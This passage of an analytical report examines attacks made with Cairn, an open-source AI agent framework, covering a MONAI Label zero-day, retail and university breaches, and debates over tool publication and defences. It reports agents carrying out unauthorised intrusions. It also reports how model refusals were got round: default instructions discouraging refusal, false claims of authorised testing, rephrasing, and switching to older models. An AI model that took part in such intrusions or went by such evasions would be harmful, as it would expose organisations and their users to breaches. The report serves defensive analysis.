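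The listing probably adds little independent support for Amazon's account. CISA's entry links only to the maintainers' advisory and fix, as Reed observes, and doesn't identify the attacks it is based on. CISA's separate assessment in the flaw's public record gives exploitation as "none". That presumably reflects slow paperwork more than a disagreement, but it is a reason not to count the listing as a second investigation.

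### Skill or persistence?

The severity score of 9.8 measures how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage could follow. It doesn't measure how hard the flaw was to find, so a simple mistake can score very high.

This one seems to have been a simple mistake. Reed calls it a basic failure to check what users send. The source code was public, path traversal is one of the oldest types of flaw in web software, and related flaws in the main MONAI toolkit were already known. Once people looked at MONAI Label more closely, they found other problems. Version 0.8.6 fixed a second path traversal flaw along with the first, and version 0.8.8 fixed two more critical flaws. Since four such flaws turned up in a small program within a few weeks, few people had probably examined it carefully before.

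AWS, which sells a penetration-testing agent, reports that the agent exploited 33 of 37 recently disclosed flaws when it started with little more than an address and a one-line hint. That test was easier than Cairn's task in that every target was sure to contain a flaw and the hint gave the agent some direction. Still, the result makes it less surprising that Cairn's agents could find and exploit a simple flaw without a hint.

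The agents succeeded less through persistence than because the operator had given them a list of addresses and one of the machines on it ran neglected software. Their longest efforts, 16 hours in one operation and more than six in another, failed, while they needed only 11 minutes against MONAI Label. A human attacker short of time might have ignored an unfamiliar medical imaging program, but the agents tried it too.

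The agents did need some skill, so the attack succeeded partly because of the language model. They had to understand an application that nobody had explained to them, find a weak point and exploit it. The flaw let them write files but did not directly give them full control of the machine, so they also had to work out how to get it. An experienced penetration tester could have done all this, though perhaps not in 11 minutes, while a beginner probably couldn't have.

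The term "zero-day" therefore makes the attack sound more sophisticated than it was. The attack used an old technique to exploit a previously unknown flaw, so it is only a modest exception to Unit 42's judgment that AI has increased the volume of attacks but not their complexity.

That isn't very reassuring, because a lot of software resembles MONAI Label. Suriq points out that research groups often set up such servers themselves, on a powerful workstation or a rented machine, where the university's central IT department may not keep them up to date. According to the project's instructions, MONAI Label isn't meant to be accessible from the internet, but at least one university seems to have exposed it. The flaw was in a version that had been available since 2024, and apparently nobody reported it until agents that cost a few dollars to run happened to try the right address.

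## Google's sighting and how the reports fit together

Google published by far the shortest account of Cairn in an attack. It is a small part of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a broad survey of how attackers use AI, which Google's threat intelligence group released on Monday 16 November. Greig, who dates the survey to the following day, reports that Google saw Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies. Google also remarked, as Amazon did four days later, on Cairn's ability to get from a target's internet address to the operator's objective.

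Journalists disagree about how many victims there were. Greig refers to "companies", but *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) mentions only one aerospace organization. The headline of *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also refers to a single intrusion. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) refers to organizations "including those in the U.S. aerospace sector", so there may have been targets in other industries.

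The attackers may not have gotten in. "Intrusion" normally means that someone did, but Otto and Matthews both describe activity "targeting" the organizations, which could include failed attempts. The safest reading is that somebody used Cairn against at least one US aerospace organization. Greig, Otto and Matthews don't identify the attacker, the date, the AI model or the outcome.

Matthews reports that attackers used Cairn in the aerospace case and a tool based on PentAGI to scan organizations in Asia. Otto mentions Cairn and PentAGI together and then lists the targets of both, so his wording could suggest that attackers also used Cairn across Asia.

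Google gave much more attention to a program it calls exploit_agent. It compares software before and after an update, works out which flaw the update fixes and attacks machines that don't have the update yet. Google found the program on an exposed server that also held stolen data. The code contained comments in Russian and, judging by the data, the main targets were French websites. Google considers this the first time attackers have fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws. In the Cairn cases with published details, people at least set the goal.

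### What a sighting can confirm

The records on an attacker's Cairn server cover the whole campaign, but they are mostly the agents' own accounts of what they did. An investigator with access to a victim's network can check whether a login worked, how much data left and what the intruder did by hand afterwards. For example, the teachers' union in Unit 42's case might be able to tell from its logs whether the attackers copied a million member records or only opened the database. Those logs would contain nothing about the other organizations on the attackers' list.

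Cairn is also hard to recognize from the victim's side. It runs on the attacker's machine, so the victim sees only the traffic its workers send, often using standard security tools. Another framework using the same model could leave much the same traces. Investigators would probably need other evidence, such as traffic from a server where they had already seen a Cairn panel. According to Matthews, Google finds that autonomous hacking tools often leave recognizable traces, but he doesn't explain how Google distinguished Cairn from other tools.

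Otto notes that Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, contributed to the survey. If Mandiant found Cairn while helping a victim, this would be the only one of the five reports that didn't rely mainly on the attackers' own records.

### The cases side by side

| | Gambit | NorForge's largest group | Unit 42 | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Attacker's server, stolen data, victims' websites | Exposed Cairn panels, some breaches confirmed | Cairn's logs | Sighting in intrusion activity | Exposed Cairn panel; maintainers confirmed the flaw |
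| Period (2026) | From July | From 25 September | August and September | | From 8 September, about 48 hours |
| Targets | Hundreds of companies, mainly online retailers | More than 1,200 sites, mainly online shops | At least 19 organizations in semiconductors, defense, civil society and other fields | US aerospace sector | Universities in East Asia |
| Breaches | At least 27 from 10 to 15 September; at least tens more since July | More than 100 reported by agents | 10 | | One, and a second that is probable |
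| Model in Cairn | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek models | GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | | |
| Human involvement | Directed the campaign through Hermes | Wrote short tactics; software created most tasks | Chose targets and goals, sometimes supplied research | | Supplied addresses and goal, directed one later session |
| Attribution | Chinese-speaking, for profit | Chinese-speaking, for profit | China-nexus, moderate confidence | | China-nexus, moderate confidence |

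The breach counts should not be added up, because some companies may appear in more than one.

In her article of 23 November, Zeljka Zorz calls Amazon the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks with Cairn. Those two months go back to Gambit's report, and her own publication had covered Unit 42's, so the remaining company is either NorForge or Google. It is probably NorForge, which published a whole study of Cairn, while Google discussed Cairn alongside several other tools.

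### One attacker or several?

The operators in the four detailed cases all seem to have been Chinese speakers, and at least three of them used DeepSeek models. This is weak evidence that they were the same people. Cairn became known through a Tencent contest, so many of its early users probably read Chinese, and DeepSeek's models are cheap.

The dates also overlap. On 10 September, when Amazon found the panel with the attacks on universities, Gambit's operator was attacking retailers. One person could have run both campaigns, because the university attacks needed very few prompts.

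The operators' setups differed more. Gambit's operator combined Cairn with two other AI programs, while the attackers in Unit 42's case ran a modified copy with slightly older DeepSeek models. These differences suggest separate operators, though a contractor who spies for a client and robs shops for extra money might well keep two setups.

Shared servers would be much better evidence. Amazon published two internet addresses from its case, but NorForge withheld the addresses of its panels to protect the victims, so outsiders can't compare the servers. NorForge might have come across the panel from Amazon's case if it was still open in October. But Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on any of the panels, so either that server was gone by then or its owner looked like an ordinary criminal.

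Gambit's operator resembles two of the attackers that NorForge found. One ran the largest group of panels, and the other, like Gambit's operator, stole a large amount of credit card data. If NorForge grouped its panels correctly, Gambit's operator can be at most one of the two.

Google and Unit 42 may have seen the same attacker and even the same victim, because the aerospace manufacturer in Google's report could be one of Unit 42's defense organizations. Unit 42 doesn't name its victims, so there is no way to check. The universities in Amazon's report match Unit 42's list less well, although both companies suspect a connection with Chinese interests.

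If each description is of a different operator, the reports cover at least seven, three described by NorForge and one by each of the other companies. There would be only four if Gambit's operator was one of NorForge's three and a single group was behind what Unit 42, Google and Amazon saw. The number is probably closer to seven, because the setups differ and anyone can easily download Cairn.

### Artex, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI

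Security agencies group Cairn with similar tools. On 30 November, CISA issued an alert on "agentic offensive frameworks", written with Canada's Cyber Centre. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) reports that the alert names Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI.

Artex is the best known of them. It became public in July, according to Marchive's *Test d'intrusion : ces frameworks agentiques détournés à des fins malveillantes* (2026), so it is about three months younger than Cairn. Like Cairn, it is open-source and runs several agents. The FBI warned in November that Artex can turn any large language model into a hacking tool that automates several stages of an intrusion, from finding a way in to taking data. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, had already given advice from Google and Mandiant on defending against such tools.

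Greig lists several attacks that used Artex. The targets included financial institutions in South Korea and Japan, and Amazon saw it in campaigns against cryptocurrency exchanges. Microsoft reported that Chinese state-backed attackers used it against ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. An attack on such a supplier can spread to its customers, so it may do more damage than dozens of separate attacks on online shops.

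Less is public about attacks with the other two. The security company ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but copies by other developers remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). For PentAGI, Matthews mentions only scanning, an early step in an attack that doesn't by itself give access to anything. The attackers used a tool based on PentAGI rather than the original, so they evidently adapt these programs, as they did with Cairn in Unit 42's case.

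### Does Cairn's generality make it more dangerous?

Sela told Greig that Cairn matters more than Artex because a generic tool is less predictable. Some of the agents' behavior supports him. At one university, the agents failed to get into a database and turned to other services on the same machine. According to Zeljka Zorz, they then collected usernames for password guessing from sources such as faculty directories and research papers. The methods also differed from one victim to the next in the retail campaign.

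It's unclear how much of this variety comes from Cairn. The language model proposes the steps, and Artex can use any language model too. A human attacker might also have looked for names in a faculty directory. A fair test would run Cairn and Artex with the same model against the same targets and compare how much their routes vary, but nobody appears to have published one.

An unpredictable route also doesn't necessarily make an attack harder to stop. If an agent reaches a default password by an unusual path, changing the password still stops it. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". CISA likewise finds that these frameworks increase the speed of attacks and the number of victims without changing the techniques. The zero-day in the medical imaging software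 is a partial exception.

Attackers have also added some of the structure that Cairn lacks, using attack skills, a separate scanner, or software that produces tasks in a fixed pattern. With these additions, Cairn is closer to a specialized hacking tool than its public code suggests.

Sela's argument would be stronger if attackers used Cairn for work that a hacking tool can't do, such as planning a fraud or sorting through stolen documents. The closest published example is the attempt to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, with no reported success. In the attacks made public so far, Artex has been used against more important targets, so the case for Cairn's greater significance depends mostly on what attackers might do with it later.

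### Why the cases can't show how common such attacks are

The open panels that NorForge and Amazon found can't show how many operators protect theirs, because nobody knows what proportion of operators leave them open. Three operators with open panels would mean six operators in total if half leave their panels open, but sixty if only one in twenty does.

All five companies also sell security products or services, and they choose what to publish. Several of their findings hold up well against other evidence, but a company that searched its customers' records for Cairn and found nothing would have little reason to announce it. Striking cases, such as a zero-day or a hundred breached companies, are also more likely to be published than an attack in which agents tried a few passwords and stopped.

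Every campaign with a known starting date had begun by 25 September, so the run of reports from September to November doesn't show that attacks were increasing. The later reports partly reflect how long investigations take and how many people had started looking. Amazon found its panel on 10 September, twelve days before Gambit published anything, but didn't report it until 20 November. NorForge started looking because of Gambit's report.

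Other biases make Cairn look less common than it is. Many victims never notice an attack, and those that do may not know which framework the attacker used. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year. Investigators have publicly linked only one zero-day to Cairn, but they often can't tell which program, if any, helped an attacker find a flaw.

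CISA's alert is the best evidence from outside the security industry. CISA has no products to sell, and it says it has responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used such frameworks against federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure, but ThreatRoundup notes that the alert gives no details. Cairn may therefore have been used in most of these incidents or in very few. Even if CISA broke the incidents down by framework, its count would leave out most online shops, which make up the majority of Cairn's known victims.

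## How maintainers and security researchers have responded

### What Cairn's maintainers have said

oritera's main statement on misuse is a disclaimer in the README for *Cairn*. oritera writes there that people should use the program only where they have "explicit authorization to operate", and that they alone are responsible for how they use it. The developers and contributors don't endorse misuse and accept no responsibility for the damage it causes.

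The disclaimer was in the README by 2 August, seven weeks before Gambit published the first report of attacks, so it isn't a response to them. By 19 October, the developer had commented on X as le1xia0, writing that Cairn "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that any harmful use was unintended, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal. le1xia0 confirmed receiving a message from Reuters but didn't immediately answer its questions. News coverage since then contains no further statement, but that reveals little about oritera's views, since a developer may stay quiet on a lawyer's advice or have nothing to add.

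The comment on X is accurate about Cairn's engine, which has no security tools of its own. But oritera also advertises Cairn as proven in penetration testing, and the README gives "get a shell" as an example of a goal, which is essentially the goal the operator in Amazon's case set the agents. The attackers were using Cairn for a task its developer had promoted, but without permission from the owners of the systems they targeted.

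A disclaimer is unlikely to stop anyone who already intends to break the law. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) points out that a very similar warning from CyberStrikeAI's developers did little to deter criminals. A disclaimer could still help a student who doesn't realize that testing a stranger's server may be a crime. It might also help oritera in court, though a court would probably also consider what oritera knew and intended.

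### The default instructions

The disclaimer fits poorly with one of Unit 42's findings, which Mirko Zorz reports: Cairn's default instructions discourage the AI model from refusing tasks.

This arguably makes the maintainers partly responsible for the attacks. Cairn doesn't check whether a target is legitimate, so once an operation has started, a refusal by the model is almost the only safeguard left. oritera weakened that safeguard for every user. It could have made the instruction optional, or required operators to state who had authorized the test. An attacker could lie about this, but a prosecutor could later use the lie as evidence.

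However, refusals are a problem for authorized testers. A penetration test consists of actions that would be crimes without permission, and a model has no reliable way to check that permission. In Lin and colleagues' university study, one framework scored nothing because the model refused to take part. A refusal halfway through a test could be worse, because the client might take the lack of findings as a sign that the system is secure.

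The default instructions may also have made little difference in the known attacks. The attackers in Unit 42's case added their own false claims that the work was authorized, so they presumably didn't need oritera's instructions. The models might have cooperated anyway. Running GLM and DeepSeek on the same tasks with and without the default instructions would show whether they mattered, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

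Models with stronger safeguards also have trouble with false claims of authorization. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who used Claude and Codex in more than 1,000 sessions. Claude flagged a policy violation only nine times and Codex once, and he usually got around the objection by rephrasing his request. He was not a skilled deceiver, since he also asked Claude to edit a resume with his full name on it. But he said his work was authorized security testing, and thousands of professionals truthfully tell the same models this every day.

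The default is still hard to defend in a program that oritera says is only for authorized use. An optional setting would serve professional testers almost as well. But changing the default now would probably stop very few attackers, because anyone can put the instruction back.

### The dispute over publishing attack tools

Security specialists were arguing about whether to publish attack tools long before AI agents existed. In 2003, HD Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made attacks. Critics objected that it would give attacks to people who couldn't have written them. Criminals did use it, but it also became a standard tool for professional testers, who can use it to show a company that a flaw is a real danger.

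Restricting access hasn't solved the problem either. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks, was available only to customers its publisher had screened, but pirated copies became popular with criminals.

The main argument for publishing Cairn is that it gives defenders cheap access to the methods attackers use. Lin and colleagues paid each professional tester $2,000, while the models for one operation in the retail attacks cost roughly $5 to $30. A small business might be able to afford the models, but it would still need someone who can run the program and understand the results.

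Some defenders evidently use Cairn, since Snorre found a "considerable number" of apparently legitimate tests on the open control panels. He calls it "highly problematic" to run a client's test on an open panel, so even defensive use is risky if the tester is careless.

Publishing Cairn's code also helps investigators. Unit 42 could compare the attackers' copy with the original and identify the added attack skills. Once Snorre knew what the panels looked like, he could easily find more with ordinary internet-scanning services. A private tool that criminals sold only to each other would be harder to investigate.

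The case against publishing tools like Cairn is that they let less skilled people attack more organizations at lower cost. CSIRT Italia, Italy's national cyberattack response team, warns that agents make even attackers "with little structure" far more effective, according to The Hacker News. Its warning covers several frameworks, including Cairn, so it doesn't show how much Cairn contributes.

Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, uses the 2016 breach of Uber to argue that there have long been more easy targets than attackers could handle. Two criminals had hired a programmer to check which leaked passwords gave access to companies' private code on GitHub, and more than 100,000 of the passwords worked. The criminals ranked the companies by the popularity of their websites, attacked Uber, and had time to use only one other set of passwords before their arrest. Almost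 all the other potential victims were safe only because nobody got around to attacking them.

Because of AI agents, a company can no longer rely on being too small or obscure to be worth an attacker's time. The largest group in NorForge's study also selected shops by their number of visitors, but its agents had time to try more than 1,200 of them, mostly without success.

### Does autonomy change the argument?

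A Metasploit user has to decide which attack might work, interpret the result and choose the next step, which takes knowledge and time. Cairn's agents can do much of this, so the old argument that a tool is only as dangerous as its user is less convincing for Cairn than it was for Metasploit.

Agents save defenders time too, but mostly in finding flaws. Someone then has to correct the software, check that the correction works and install it without disrupting anything important. In the MONAI Label case, the agents needed 11 minutes, while the finished fix took 34 days to reach users. Defenders also have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one.

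Defenders have some advantages because they can give agents the source code, let them test a program before it goes online and repeat the test after each change. A software developer who does this routinely may benefit more from Cairn than an attacker does, but a university department that installed a program two years ago and has nobody to maintain it probably won't. Autonomous tools are therefore likely to widen the gap between organizations that can fix flaws quickly and those that can't.

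If oritera had never published Cairn, most of the known attackers would probably have used something else. Several similar frameworks are available, and the man in Help Net Security's case breached 14 companies with the help of ordinary coding agents. But the developer of every such tool can make the same argument, and together the tools reduce the resources an attack requires.

### GitHub and the limits of removal

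GitHub revised its rules on security software in 2021. Researchers had objected when it removed another researcher's demonstration of an attack on Exchange, email software made by GitHub's parent company, Microsoft. The revised rules explicitly allow dual-use software, which both defenders and attackers can use. They forbid using GitHub itself in an attack, for example to deliver malicious software to victims. GitHub can restrict a dual-use project in rare cases of widespread abuse, if an ongoing attack relies on GitHub for distribution.

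Cairn seems to be allowed under these rules. Attackers may have downloaded it from GitHub, but they ran it on their own servers. Press coverage of the attacks mentions no action by GitHub against the project, and Zeljka Zorz still linked to its GitHub page on 23 November.

ThreatBook decided to remove CyberStrikeAI about two months after buying it. By then, the project had more than 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks on GitHub, according to The Hacker News, which helps explain why copies survived. ThreatBook warned users to question whether such copies were safe.

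That warning points to a drawback of removal. Attackers who already have the program lose only future updates, but honest testers who want to start using it must now trust a stranger's copy.

Removing Cairn would have much the same result. Forks normally survive when an owner deletes the original, and the license lets people keep sharing their copies. Removal would inconvenience newcomers because the recommended setup downloads a ready-made container from GitHub, but they could still find another copy or run Cairn without containers.

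Shutting down attackers' servers is likely to do more good. In 2024, police forces and companies in several countries targeted pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, and hosting companies took down nearly 600 of the 690 internet addresses that investigators had flagged. NorForge has also tried to have malicious Cairn panels taken offline. A takedown can interrupt a campaign, although the attacker may rent another server within hours.

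Cobalt Strike's publisher could accuse criminals of using pirated copies, which helped it get a court order against their servers in 2023. Cairn's license lets anyone run it, so oritera probably couldn't make the same complaint.

### What the model developers can do

Published accounts of the attacks include no response from Zhipu or DeepSeek, whose models didn't refuse in the case Unit 42 described. If the attackers used the companies' own services, the companies could have closed those accounts without announcing it.

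A model developer can look for suspicious activity on its service, block customers and train its next model to refuse more attacks. None of these measures affects a model that someone has already downloaded. Resellers can also act against attackers who use models through them. Gambit's retail attacker, for example, paid for models through an OpenRouter account, which OpenRouter could have closed.

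Stricter safeguards have some effect. Newer Anthropic models refused the retail attacker's requests, so the attacker went back to an older one. But a single refusal achieves little when other models are available. Safeguards would work better if most developers adopted them, though attackers could still run older open models.

It's not always clear which developer's safeguards failed. Claims Journal reports that the most active hacker in NorForge's study appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Since Claude Code can also run other companies' models, this doesn't establish that the hacker used an Anthropic model.

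### Unit 42's advice: get the basics right

Unit 42 recommends protecting accounts and logins, exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates, all measures that security teams have known for years. According to Mirko Zorz, Unit 42 reasons that the usual defenses still work because AI hasn't made the attacks more complex.

The known breaches mostly support this. At the semiconductor company, the attackers guessed a password. A second login step, such as a code from an app, would probably have stopped them. The industry standards body could have prevented strangers from changing its ballot document by restricting access to its cloud storage. The teachers' union needed better checks on how people created accounts. This last case is harder to prevent, because an organization may not know its software contains such a mistake, and if it wrote the software itself, nobody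 else will send it an update.

Security updates couldn't have prevented the attack on MONAI Label, but keeping the server off the public internet would have closed that route. Reducing exposure is especially valuable against zero-days because it works even if nobody knows about the flaw.

The failed attacks on universities also show that basic protection matters. The agents tried to guess passwords and failed. They also failed to take over the Redis server, even though it didn't require a login, according to Zeljka Zorz. Running a database without a login is still risky, but this case shows that access to one doesn't always give an attacker full control of the server.

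CSIRT Italia warned that its investigators had seen agents combine individually minor flaws into a serious attack. Many organizations fix the most severe flaws first and put off the rest, sometimes indefinitely. That was a reasonable way to save effort when few attackers had the patience to combine minor flaws. It's riskier when an agent can spend two days trying, so organizations may need to deal with more of the flaws they used to put off.

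### Amazon's advice: respond faster

Amazon puts more emphasis on speed. Greig reports that CJ Moses told readers an agent that exploits a zero-day in minutes finishes "faster than many security operations centers can manually triage an alert". A security operations center is the team that monitors an organization's systems, and triage means deciding which alerts need attention. Moses also notes that the agents worked for 16 hours without a break, so they could be active while that team was asleep.

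The obvious remedy is to let software respond first, for example by blocking an address after many failed logins or disconnecting a server that starts behaving strangely, and then alert a person. This can prevent a great deal of damage, but false alarms are disruptive. An hour without a server that labels research images is a nuisance, but disconnecting a system that doctors need during an operation could be dangerous, so a hospital can't automate every response.

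Speed also mattered less in most of the known attacks than the 11 minutes suggest. Successful intrusions in NorForge's largest group typically took most of a day, and anyone monitoring logins would easily notice tens of thousands of failures. Even in the MONAI Label attack, the agents took full control only in a later session. The time between the sessions isn't public, but someone at the university who read an alert after an hour might still have been able to prevent the takeover.

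Many organizations can therefore benefit from better monitoring without responding within minutes, as long as they notice an attack that continues all night. An automatic limit on failed logins is a good first step because it's inexpensive, works at any hour and seldom causes much harm when it's triggered by mistake.

Unit 42's and Amazon's advice is compatible. Strong logins and fewer exposed systems reduce the number of successful attacks, while a fast response limits the damage from those that still succeed. An organization with little money should usually start by strengthening logins and exposing fewer systems, since automated monitoring is of limited use if attackers can log in with a default password and look like ordinary users.

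### Advisers with something to sell

Both companies profit when organizations worry about these attacks. Unit 42 published its findings on a page that lists 13 Palo Alto Networks products and services above the text, including tools for detecting attacks and a service for responding to them. Amazon sells its cloud customers automated threat detection and an AI agent for penetration testing. Amazon also emphasizes attacks that are too fast for people to handle, which gives customers a reason to buy such products.

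Unit 42's advice looks less self-serving, because an organization can change a default password or take a forgotten server offline without buying anything. But Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, also benefits from this advice, because it agreed in 2025 to buy CyberArk, which sells protection for logins and accounts.

The published attacks support most of the two companies' advice, but their commercial interest is a reason to be skeptical about how much a particular product would help. Neither company's advice comes with a test in which Cairn attacks the same network with and without the company's products. Until someone runs one, the best-supported measures are those that would have blocked a known breach, and several of them are free.
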